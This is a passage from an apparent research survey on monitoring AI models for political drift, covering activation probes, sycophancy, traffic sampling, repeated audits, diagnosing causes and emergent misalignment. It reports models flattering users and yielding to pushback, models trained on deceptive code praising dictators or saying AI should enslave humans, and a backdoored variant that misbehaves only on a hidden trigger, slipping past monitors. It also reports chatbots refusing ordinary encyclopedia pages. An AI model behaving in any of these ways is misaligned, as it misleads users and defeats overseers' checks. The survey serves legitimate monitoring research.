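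Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this from single traits to a model's whole character. They instructed three open-weight models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and collected 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role. They averaged the activations for each role, then calculated the assistant axis by subtracting the mean of all the roles from the average for the model's normal answers. A high projection onto this axis means that the model's activations resemble those of its usual assistant character.

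They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

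This creates a problem for probing, because the probe is the latest message. A dry policy question may pull the model back toward its usual character and hide the drift it was meant to measure. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a model played a criminal, and ordinary requests for explanations then gradually returned it to the assistant range. A monitor should therefore grade the replies in the original conversation as well as the answers on the branches.

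The axis predicts behavior moderately well. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The opening answer's position correlated with the share of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, accounting for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role, although both are about equally far from the assistant. The researchers also tested causation by stopping activations from moving too far from the assistant end. Harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss of performance on standard tests.

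The result does not hold for every measure of character. Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of one model, Qwen 3 32B, back toward the assistant end after a long session. The projection recovered, but the answers did not become more like a typical assistant's.

Outsiders usually cannot take these measurements because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, and their services return text, not activations. Lu and colleagues used downloadable models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, none of which was a frontier model. For closed systems, outsiders have to work from the text. *SPASM* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to ask a simulated character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during a conversation, then measure how far the meaning of the answers has moved.

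Neither method measures political stance. A socialist union organizer and a libertarian blogger could be equally far from the assistant character and disagree about taxes. A model could also stay polite and careful while its answers on immigration moved steadily to one side. Character and stance are still related. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found that giving models a persona changed their answers to the Political Compass quiz, but not always in the expected direction. When the persona included a left-libertarian label, three of the four smallest models moved right on economics. A change in character is therefore a reason to run the political probes, which are the only way to tell whether stances have moved and in which direction.

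### When a change of stance is reasonable

A model that never changed its answer would be useless to someone with new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. By this standard, a model may be acting reasonably when it accepts a false claim from a source with an excellent record, but not when it gives up a false belief only because the user insisted.

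Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two kinds of change separately:

unsupported yielding = correct answers abandoned after mere pushback / all initially correct answers

rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / all initially wrong answers

A good model has a low rate of yielding and a high rate of updating. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, yielded in 70.5 percent of cases and updated in 60.7 percent. Training it to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions cut yielding by 32.9 percentage points but also cut updating by 53.7 points, a loss that measuring yielding alone would have missed.

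Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. They suggested right and wrong answers to factual questions and attributed them either to the user or to a reliable source such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of the reliable source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent and 98 percent. Opus was more resistant to suggestions from both sources and distinguished less between them, which the user figures alone would not show.

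Both studies used questions with known answers, but political questions often combine facts with values. A monitor can adapt the method by writing sound and unsound arguments for each side of an issue. It can sort them with the test in *Pander Score* (2026), which uses a judge model to assess whether the user's message adds novel, credible and meaningful evidence. A relevant new study on gun permits would pass, while repetition, anger or an irrelevant statistic would fail. Reviewers with opposing politics should check that the sound arguments for the two sides are about equally strong.

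Suppose system A changes its answer after 60 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones, while system B does so after 12 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones. A test with only unsound arguments would give both systems the same score, although B rarely changes its answer in response to sound arguments. The monitor should also compare how often a system accepts sound arguments from each political side. If it accepts 60 percent of those for stricter permits but only 30 percent of those for looser ones, it is applying a higher standard of evidence to arguments for looser permits.

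Even a sound argument may justify only part of a change in a model's views. A good study might reasonably alter a model's estimate of how many shootings a permit law prevents. But a verdict on the law also depends on values, so a model that first declines to judge the law and then endorses it has gone further than the study justifies. The monitor should test the estimate and the verdict separately.

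## Sampling real conversations

Scripted tests contain only the questions that the people monitoring a model thought to ask. A sample of real conversations with a product shows what users ask, how they word it, and what answers they get while search, memory and filters are running.

Most political requests are practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used AI models to label users' messages in three public collections totaling 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Of the political messages, 65 percent asked for information or an explanation, 13 percent for help with writing, and 12 percent for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Opinions and arguments made up 9 percent. In WildChat, the largest collection, 4.8 percent of political conversations were about elections and voting, compared with 18.7 percent about government services. A slant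 in such answers would probably lie in what a summary leaves out or which terms a draft uses, and a test that only asks a model for its opinions would miss it.

Politics is also more common in long conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6 percent of conversations with one user message and 12.4 percent of those with eleven or more. Part of this difference arises because Zu counts a conversation as political if any message in it is, so longer conversations have more chances to qualify. But a monitor that tests only opening questions will miss the political answers that come later.

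### Who can see live traffic

Only the company that runs a product can sample all its conversations. Outsiders can use public collections, but these contain chats that people agreed to share, and the mix of topics varies with how they shared them. Politics appears in 3.3 percent of conversations in WildChat, whose users consented to data collection to use a public ChatGPT service, and in 18.7 percent of those in ShareChat, which consists of chats that users made public through share links.

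Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages. They were free to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. None of the projects was about political stances, but the same arrangement could let outsiders count one-sided answers in real conversations.

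Its main weakness is that nobody can read a conversation to check whether Claude labeled it correctly. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic discarded all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A question about political slant therefore needs an answer option such as "none".

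### OpenAI's estimate and its denominator

The October 2025 estimate by OpenAI that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses show signs of political bias covers all of ChatGPT's traffic. That includes recipes, computer code and homework, where political bias could hardly occur. The share of political responses that are biased is more informative, and its upper limit is

0.01% / (political share of all responses)

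If 1 percent of all responses are political, up to 1 percent of the political responses could be biased, and if only 0.2 percent are political, up to 5 percent of them could be.

OpenAI attributes its low estimate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, but did not report how rare they are. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated in October) cites the same evaluation and gives no newer estimate. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) reports that politics made up about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity was below 0.5 percent of Claude's use that year, but rose to just over 1 percent in the weeks before the US election.

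The table applies OpenAI's limit to several published shares:

| What counts as political | Share of conversations | Limit on the biased share |
|---|---|---|
| Anything involving government or public policy (WildChat) | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Conversations mainly about politics (Claude, US) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a stance (WildChat) | 0.27% | 3.7% |

These limits are rough, because the shares come from other sets of users and count conversations, while OpenAI counted responses. They also depend on the definition, and Zu's includes questions about how a government benefit works, which rarely invite a political answer. The last row may be the most relevant, since OpenAI's tests found the most bias on emotionally charged questions.

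A tiny percentage of answers can still be a large number. Zu cites an OpenAI report that people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If each message got one answer, 0.01 percent of answers would be 1.8 million a week.

OpenAI did not publish the size of its sample either. If none of n sampled responses is biased, the true rate is below 3/n with about 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent therefore takes at least 30,000 responses. If 1 percent of them were political, the sample would contain only 300 political answers, too few to compare topics or detect a modest change. OpenAI also did not say how high a response had to score to count as showing signs of bias.

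A better design first filters the traffic for political conversations and then grades a large sample of those. The filter needs checking too, because including answers to nonpolitical messages makes the share of biased answers look smaller. On 3,000 messages that people had also labeled, Zu's classifier found 92 percent of the political ones, but 23 percent of the messages it marked as political were not political.

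### Describing values without a target

A company can also study its traffic without first deciding what a good answer is. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from about a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. A Claude model then labeled the values in each conversation, where a value was any normative consideration that appeared to influence Claude's response. For example, if a user complained about a role at work that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

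The researchers identified 3,307 different values, which they grouped as practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective or personal. The most common were "helpfulness" and "professionalism", each in about 23 percent of conversations, and "transparency", in 17 percent. Other values depended on the task. For example, "historical accuracy" was unusually common when people asked about controversial historical events. Claude supported the user's values in 43 percent of conversations, reframed them in 7 percent and resisted them in 5 percent.

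These figures are not scores, so a monitor could repeat the analysis after a release, report that "historical accuracy" had become rarer in answers about controversial events, and leave readers to decide whether that was bad. The method can also reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. Huang and colleagues followed rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" to conversations in which users may have bypassed Claude's safeguards.

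However, the labels are too broad to track political stances. An answer supporting a wealth tax and one opposing it could both be labeled "fairness". When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value as the user 20 percent of the time, and the labels can't show whether that was sycophancy or a sensible response. Claude may also bias the results when it labels Claude's answers, for instance by finding helpfulness too readily. To detect political drift, a monitor would have to label stances on specific issues, and someone would have to choose those issues.

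### When the questions change and the system does not

With fixed probes, the monitor controls what it asks. In live traffic, a change in users' questions can look like a change in the system. Suppose people ask only about immigration and tax, and the system's behavior on each topic stays the same:

| Topic | One-sided answers | Share of questions in March | Share of questions in April |
|---|---|---|---|
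| Immigration | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Tax | 5% | 70% | 40% |

The total share of one-sided answers is

March: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 5% = 9.5%

April: 0.60 × 20% + 0.40 × 5% = 14%

The total rises by 4.5 percentage points although the system has not changed. To remove the effect of the changed mix, the monitor weights April's rate for each topic by that topic's share of questions in March. The result is 9.5 percent again.

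Holding the mix fixed can reverse a conclusion. If an update had lowered the one-sided rate on immigration to 15 percent in April, the raw total would still have risen, to 11 percent. With March's mix, the total would have fallen to 8 percent, correctly showing an improvement.

How people use AI models can change substantially. In Brazil, requests for writing briefly exceeded 40 percent of the ChatGPT conversations analyzed in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), then fell sharply. Elections also shift political use. In eight US states with primaries in May 2026, politics rose from about 0.4 percent of Claude conversations in April to about 0.5 percent in May, while its share barely changed in 22 states that voted later.

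Users may also change how they ask about the same topics. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump. Among US users' political conversations, the share in which the user took a stance rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Users elsewhere showed no clear change. Because charged questions tend to draw more biased answers, an unchanged system could have appeared more biased overnight. A monitor would need to hold fixed the shares of neutral, slanted and charged questions as well as the mix of topics, because stance-taking rose just as much in conversations about subjects other than the election.

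Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of correction in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of how companion chatbots respond to emotional distress rather than politics. In one part of the audit, 110 people talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks. The share of its replies that included a follow-up question fell by 6.2 percentage points. The researchers sorted users' messages into five categories, including requests for help and distress with an outside cause, and recalculated the weekly rates as if each category had kept its first-week share. The decline was then 6.3 points, so a change in the mix of messages across these categories could not explain it.

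In that study the mix had hardly changed, so there was little to correct. Chu and colleagues also point out that users may have disclosed more within a category as the weeks passed, and the correction cannot remove that effect. The correction also needs enough conversations in each category, and it can't handle a topic with no baseline, such as a new war. The monitor should report such topics separately. Running fixed probes at the same time provides a check. If the raw total rises while the probe results and the fixed-mix rate stay level, the change probably came from the users rather than the system.

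### Privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This makes it difficult to check whether a product treats liberals and conservatives differently, because sorting real users by their inferred politics means profiling them.

A monitor can avoid much of this by labeling only the topic and the system's answer, and by using scripted users for comparisons between political groups. Huang and colleagues also limited what they extracted about users. If someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a reunion said it should strengthen family bonds, the model could record "family bonds", but it was not supposed to infer a concern for poorer relatives from a mention of cost. Even a stated opinion is sensitive if it can be traced to a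 person, so monitors need further protections.

Aggregation means releasing only totals and general descriptions. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's analysis tool, acknowledges that totals can still expose a group. For example, a report on political questions in a language that one small community speaks could reveal that community's views without naming anyone. The processing can also fail to protect individual chats. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65 percent of synthetic medical chats in a local copy of the tool. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the pilot's data and could not, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not consider a strong enough attacker.

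Minimum group sizes remove any category with too few people or conversations, but readers can sometimes work out what was removed. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations lists 70 percent with low frustration and 29 percent with medium, so the missing conversation must have high frustration. Minimums also hide the small groups that a monitor may most need to check. Of the eleven states that held congressional primaries in May 2026, three had too few political conversations to be included in Anthropic's data for both months.

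Repeated monitoring adds another risk, because someone might be able to identify people by comparing one week's totals with the next. Anthropic thinks combining its studies would be an ineffective way to identify people, since each study uses a separate random sample, but it would reconsider this view if it supported research that follows usage over time.

Deleting conversations after a short period, such as 30 days, and keeping only the totals limits what a leak or a court order can expose. But the monitor then can't rescore old answers when it changes its grader, or send old questions to a new release. A monitor that needs to do either could keep a small set of conversations from users who have agreed to longer storage.

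Researchers can read donated conversations in full and with consent, but donors choose which ones to give. In ShareChat, 28 percent of political conversations contain a stance from the user, compared with 8 percent in WildChat, so an auditor who relied on shared chats would see far more political argument than is typical. Many donations are also unusable. Chu and colleagues received 553 transcripts from users of Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. The transcripts also did not record how users had set up their Character.AI characters, so the researchers could not separate the platform's behavior from the characters'. Donated chats are therefore a good source of realistic wording for probes, but they can't reliably show how often a product gives one-sided answers.

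## What repeated audits have found, and tracing a change to its cause

The clearest evidence of drift comes from audits that repeatedly ask the same systems the same questions, because users' questions change from week to week. The main audits have measured different things, including the wording of whole answers, refusals, and positions on a left-right scale. All of them found changes, but tracing a change to its cause takes further tests.

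### Sudden jumps in wording and refusals

The largest of these audits is the 2024 election study by Cen and colleagues, which collected more than 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The team wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 versions, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. They separated questions whose answers could change with the news, such as which candidate voters trust on the economy, from those whose answers should not, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024. They also asked 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If answers to all these questions change suddenly at the same time, the whole system has probably changed, but if only the election answers do, a new election safeguard is a more likely cause.

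The study also recorded a jump on September 24, in addition to those on September 3 and in early October. On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a "net unfavorable rating" for Kamala Harris, but the next day it wrote of "the challenges she faces in public perception." The jump appeared only in questions that news could affect, even though the model had no access to the news. Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause. Answers from models without web access also fluctuated from day to day, even with the randomness setting at zero.

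*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project, which measures refusals. The team chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web, and matched them with 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, the team sends each page to the models and asks them to repeat it. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, and DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. On the 20 topics censored on the Chinese web, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent and GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent.

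The jumps on Israel and abortion don't show up in these averages. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later. These changes look large partly because each topic has so few pages. GPT-5's jump came from refusals on two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

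To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. A page with a 75 percent refusal rate has a one-in-four chance of passing a single test, so its earlier pass is only weak evidence that refusals increased. The result for "Abortion" is stronger evidence. If GPT-4.1 had always refused that page 88 percent of the time, the page would have passed two earlier rounds in a row only about 1 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues reasonably conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. They did not report similar reruns for Israel.

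### A possible move to the right

Two other audits looked at the political direction of drift. *Changing Tunes* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Each week, the models answered 200 questions based on real regulatory changes across 12 political topics. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, by an amount that varied with topic and model. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the answers also became more hedged.

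The drift and the hedging may partly be the same change. Suppose a model takes the left side in 40 of 100 answers, the right side in 20 and neither side in 40. Scoring these as −1, +1 and 0 gives an average of −0.20. If the model stops taking sides in half of the left-leaning answers and half of the right-leaning ones, the counts become 20, 10 and 70, and the average is −0.10. The average has moved right, but no answer has switched from left to right.

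In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 using political and personality questionnaires. They collected 4,000 answers from date-stamped versions, which OpenAI could not replace under the same name during the study. The newer models appeared less left-leaning but still had progressive personality profiles. *“Turning right”?* (2025) reached a similar result with more than 3,000 runs of the Political Compass quiz on older versions of ChatGPT. The later of these versions had moved right but remained in the libertarian-left part of the chart.

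Other tests have produced conflicting results. In the data from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 is further left on economics than GPT-3.5, by 0.88 points in English and 1.62 in Spanish. Their averages include Argentine roles, which may explain part of the conflict. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared chatbots in 2025 with a 2024 study that used the same prompts, and found a noticeable shift only in Grok. Grok moved right on the Political Compass, but a Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

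Across repeated audits, models' answers change. Most of the changes are small, and they affect some topics and models more than others. The evidence for a general shift to the political right is weaker, because the result depends on the questionnaire, the language and how hedged answers are scored.

### Why the audits do not prove intent

None of these audits shows that a company meant to change a model's political answers. The abortion jump coincided with the Texas debate on abortion medication. But AI Watchman follows 52 categories of social issues, most of which are often in the news, so some jumps will coincide with a relevant event by chance.

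The Israel result has a similar weakness. Refusals rose in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 or OpenAI's separate moderation filter. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model, but an accidental fault in that model would look the same from outside.

Evidence of intent usually has to come from people or documents. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, according to Brookings, a new version named low birth rates instead. Musk's post makes the intent clear, but an audit without it would have recorded only two different answers.

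### Checking the monitor first

The search for a cause should start with the monitor's own tools, because they are the easiest to check. The monitor rescores old answers with the current grader, confirms that the questions and settings are unchanged, and reads some of the answers.

Several of the jumps above could have misled an auditor who skipped this step. In Cen and colleagues' data, the answers of a search-equipped version of GPT-4o jumped in mid-October 2024. The researchers read the answers and found that more of them were incomplete, probably because the study cut every answer off after 128 tokens (words or parts of words). In AI Watchman's first round, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals. From August 15, 2025, the team shortened such texts and retried them, which by itself could lower the refusal rate. This change does not explain the Israel jump, which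 came later.

The researchers may also have caused the September 3 jump in the election study themselves, since two competing companies are unlikely to have made similar changes on the same day by chance. The study's Perplexity model also switched versions that day, so the researchers may have changed other parts of their software too. However, Gemini showed no jump even though they queried it with the same software, which is evidence against this explanation.

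A rerun of the Washington Post's June 2026 test shows how much a few instructions can matter. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, removed the Post's conditions one after another:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, as the Post reported | 80% | 43.3% |
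| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

An auditor whose only change between two rounds was to drop the word limit would have reported an 18-point improvement in GPT-5.5. The last row is less comparable with the others because it includes only the questions on which at least 30 percent of each party supports its own side's answer. Under stricter scoring, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers to these remaining questions still showed at least some preference for the left, so the rerun does not show that the model is neutral.

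### Finding which part of the system changed

If the change survives these checks, the monitor compares the consumer product with the developer interface. A change that appears only in the product probably comes from its system prompt, filters, memory or routing. A change that appears in both suggests that the cause is the model or something else the two services share. This comparison works only if the monitor tested both before the change, because they may always have differed. The three changes that Vasilyev noticed in autumn 2026 were all in chat apps, and he had no parallel record from the developer interfaces.

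Next, the monitor turns search off. If the answers return to their old pattern, the cause is probably the web pages or the search tool. In September 2024, the version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with search began citing polls on whether voters trusted Harris or Trump more on the economy, while the version without search kept referring to an unnamed "Democratic candidate". A change in the sources an answer cites does not by itself show a change in its stance. Brookings found that Truth Social's chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and still scored left of center on both quizzes.

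The monitor can then send the same questions to dated versions of the model. If the old version still gives the old answers and the new version gives the new ones, the cause is probably the new model. GPT-4o's jump in October 2024 came when OpenAI redirected the general name "gpt-4o" to a newer dated version. But the service behind a dated name can still change. The team used a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its answers still jumped on September 3. If an old version's answers have changed too, the monitor should recheck its own software and the filters and servers around the model.

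Published system prompts and release notes can suggest a specific cause, which the monitor can then test. In this invented case, the share of one-sided answers about gun permits in a chat app rises from 30 to 45 percent in a week:

| Check | One-sided answers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers, current grader | 31% | The grader explains about 1 point |
| Developer interface, no system prompt | 30%, as before | The model has probably not changed |
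| App with search off | 44% | Search explains very little |
| Developer interface with the app's old prompt | 30% | The old prompt has no effect on this measure |
| Developer interface with the app's new prompt | 43% | The new prompt explains most of the rise |

The last two rows are the most convincing because only the prompt differs between them. The monitor could then remove one sentence of the new prompt at a time to find which one caused the change.

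### What Grok's system prompts explained

On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said the person had bypassed its review of prompt changes.

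xAI said it had edited the prompt of the bot on X, so comparing the bot with the developer interface would probably have located the change. The baseball answer also shows why a political monitor needs some nonpolitical questions. A monitor that asked only about abortion, taxes and gun permits might have missed the fault unless a reply brought up South African politics.

Grok's own explanation, that its prompt told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, was less useful because models can invent such explanations. xAI did not disclose who made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompt from then on.

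Two months later, over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and the bot then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The published prompt was only part of the evidence of the cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, suggests that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it collects all probably contributed.

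xAI blamed an update to other code that ran before the bot's replies. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it had brought back old instructions, and these stayed active for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the company said an old instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. If so, someone who had read only the published prompt might not have seen every instruction that was in use.

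Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On July 12 he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction can bring out something a model learned in training. But if the model was the same on July 6 as on July 8, its training cannot explain why the behavior began suddenly. Running that model on the same posts with and without the old instructions would show how much the instructions and the model each contributed, but outsiders lacked access to the full setup.

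### What a provider can add

The last step is to ask the provider, because only the company can see its internal changes. Auditors should ask which component changed, when, for which users, and whether the company's own tests detected the effect. A general statement that the company values neutrality does not help to find a cause.

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update shows how useful a detailed explanation can be. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

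OpenAI's standard tests and small user trial had looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Outsiders could observe the flattery but not the new training signal. The account comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can check it by rerunning the training without that signal.

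### Which stage of training sets a stance

The diagnostic steps may show that a new model is responsible, but not what in its training changed its answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied this by testing small open models at many points during training. They used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. At each point, a model gave five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o labeled every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. For each stance, they calculated

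drift = average probability of the stance after training − average probability before

The first stage they studied was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It changed stances quickly. One Llama model trained on WildChat conversations became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration and came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive. The training examples explain much of the difference, since 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

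Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. A company that replaces its general training examples could therefore unintentionally change a model's stance on immigration. This is another reason a jump at a new release does not prove that the company made a political decision.

The second stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage usually has little effect on stances, because the two answers in standard datasets tend to differ in style rather than position. On climate change, however, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, which would be large for the purpose of monitoring political opinions.

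The researchers also built 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. The effect of training on these pairs depended on the method. When training rewarded support for immigration, the model's support rose by 53 points with one method, by 15 with another, and hardly at all with a third, which penalizes movement away from the earlier model. So preference training can change a model's stances if the preferred answers consistently take one side. The GPT-4o case may be similar, if users consistently gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them.

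These models are much smaller than those in leading products, which companies train in more complicated ways. Bhatia and colleagues mention later work on Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety behavior, so the result is somewhat more likely to apply to large models.

### When narrow training changes broad attitudes

Training a model on one narrow task can also change its answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, including one about gender roles and one about what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned,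 for example praising dictators or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In a control, the examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not develop the broad change, so the code alone does not explain it. The cause seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant's character, since the assistant deceives the user in the original set and helps with a legitimate request in the control.

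Later studies reproduced the effect with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and up to 40 percent of the models' answers were misaligned. The harmful medical advice in Kaplan's drift experiments had a related effect on answers about taking resources. OpenAI researchers found a pattern in a model's activations that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and helped control the misalignment. They could largely reverse it by training on a few hundred good examples.

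### Early warning of wider faults

These experiments are the best evidence that stance monitoring could work as an early warning system. If training on deceptive code can change a model's answers about gender roles, monitoring those answers might reveal a fault in the code training. Open-ended moral questions are the most useful for this, because a model could start to praise dictators without moving left or right on taxes, and a left-right average might not change at all.

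Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger it seemed normal, so anyone monitoring it without knowing the trigger would have missed the fault.

The real incidents offer less support for stance audits, because people noticed the Grok and GPT-4o faults while using the products. Timing was part of the difficulty with Grok in July 2025, when the old instructions were active for 16 hours. A quick test at a random moment once every two weeks would have had about a 5 percent chance of falling in that window, and a daily test about a 67 percent chance. Checking the published prompt might have given several days' warning if the instruction from the July 4 weekend caused the fault, but none if the hidden code change did.

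A daily test from a new account might also have missed the GPT-4o fault, because a model can't agree with opinions the user has not expressed. Scripted users who stated opposing views would have been more likely to reveal it.

False alarms are the other problem. Most of the jumps in the repeated audits have no known connection to a wider fault. In an invented example, 5 of 100 releases have a serious fault, and a stance monitor raises an alarm for 3 of them and for 19 of the 95 sound releases. Only 3 of its 22 alarms, or 14 percent, are for releases with a serious fault. Nobody has yet measured the real numbers by following many releases and comparing stance alarms with faults that other tests later confirmed.

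For now, a change in a model's political stance is a good reason to test its honesty, sycophancy and safety, but it is weak evidence that the model will fail any of those tests. Teams that want earlier warning should add open moral questions, scripted users with opposing views and a few questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and run this short set every day.

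## How monitoring can enforce a political view

A political bias score at first describes a system, but it can end up controlling what the system tells people. Someone publishes the score, companies start trying to score well, a large buyer makes a good score a condition of sale, and a government may then require it by law.

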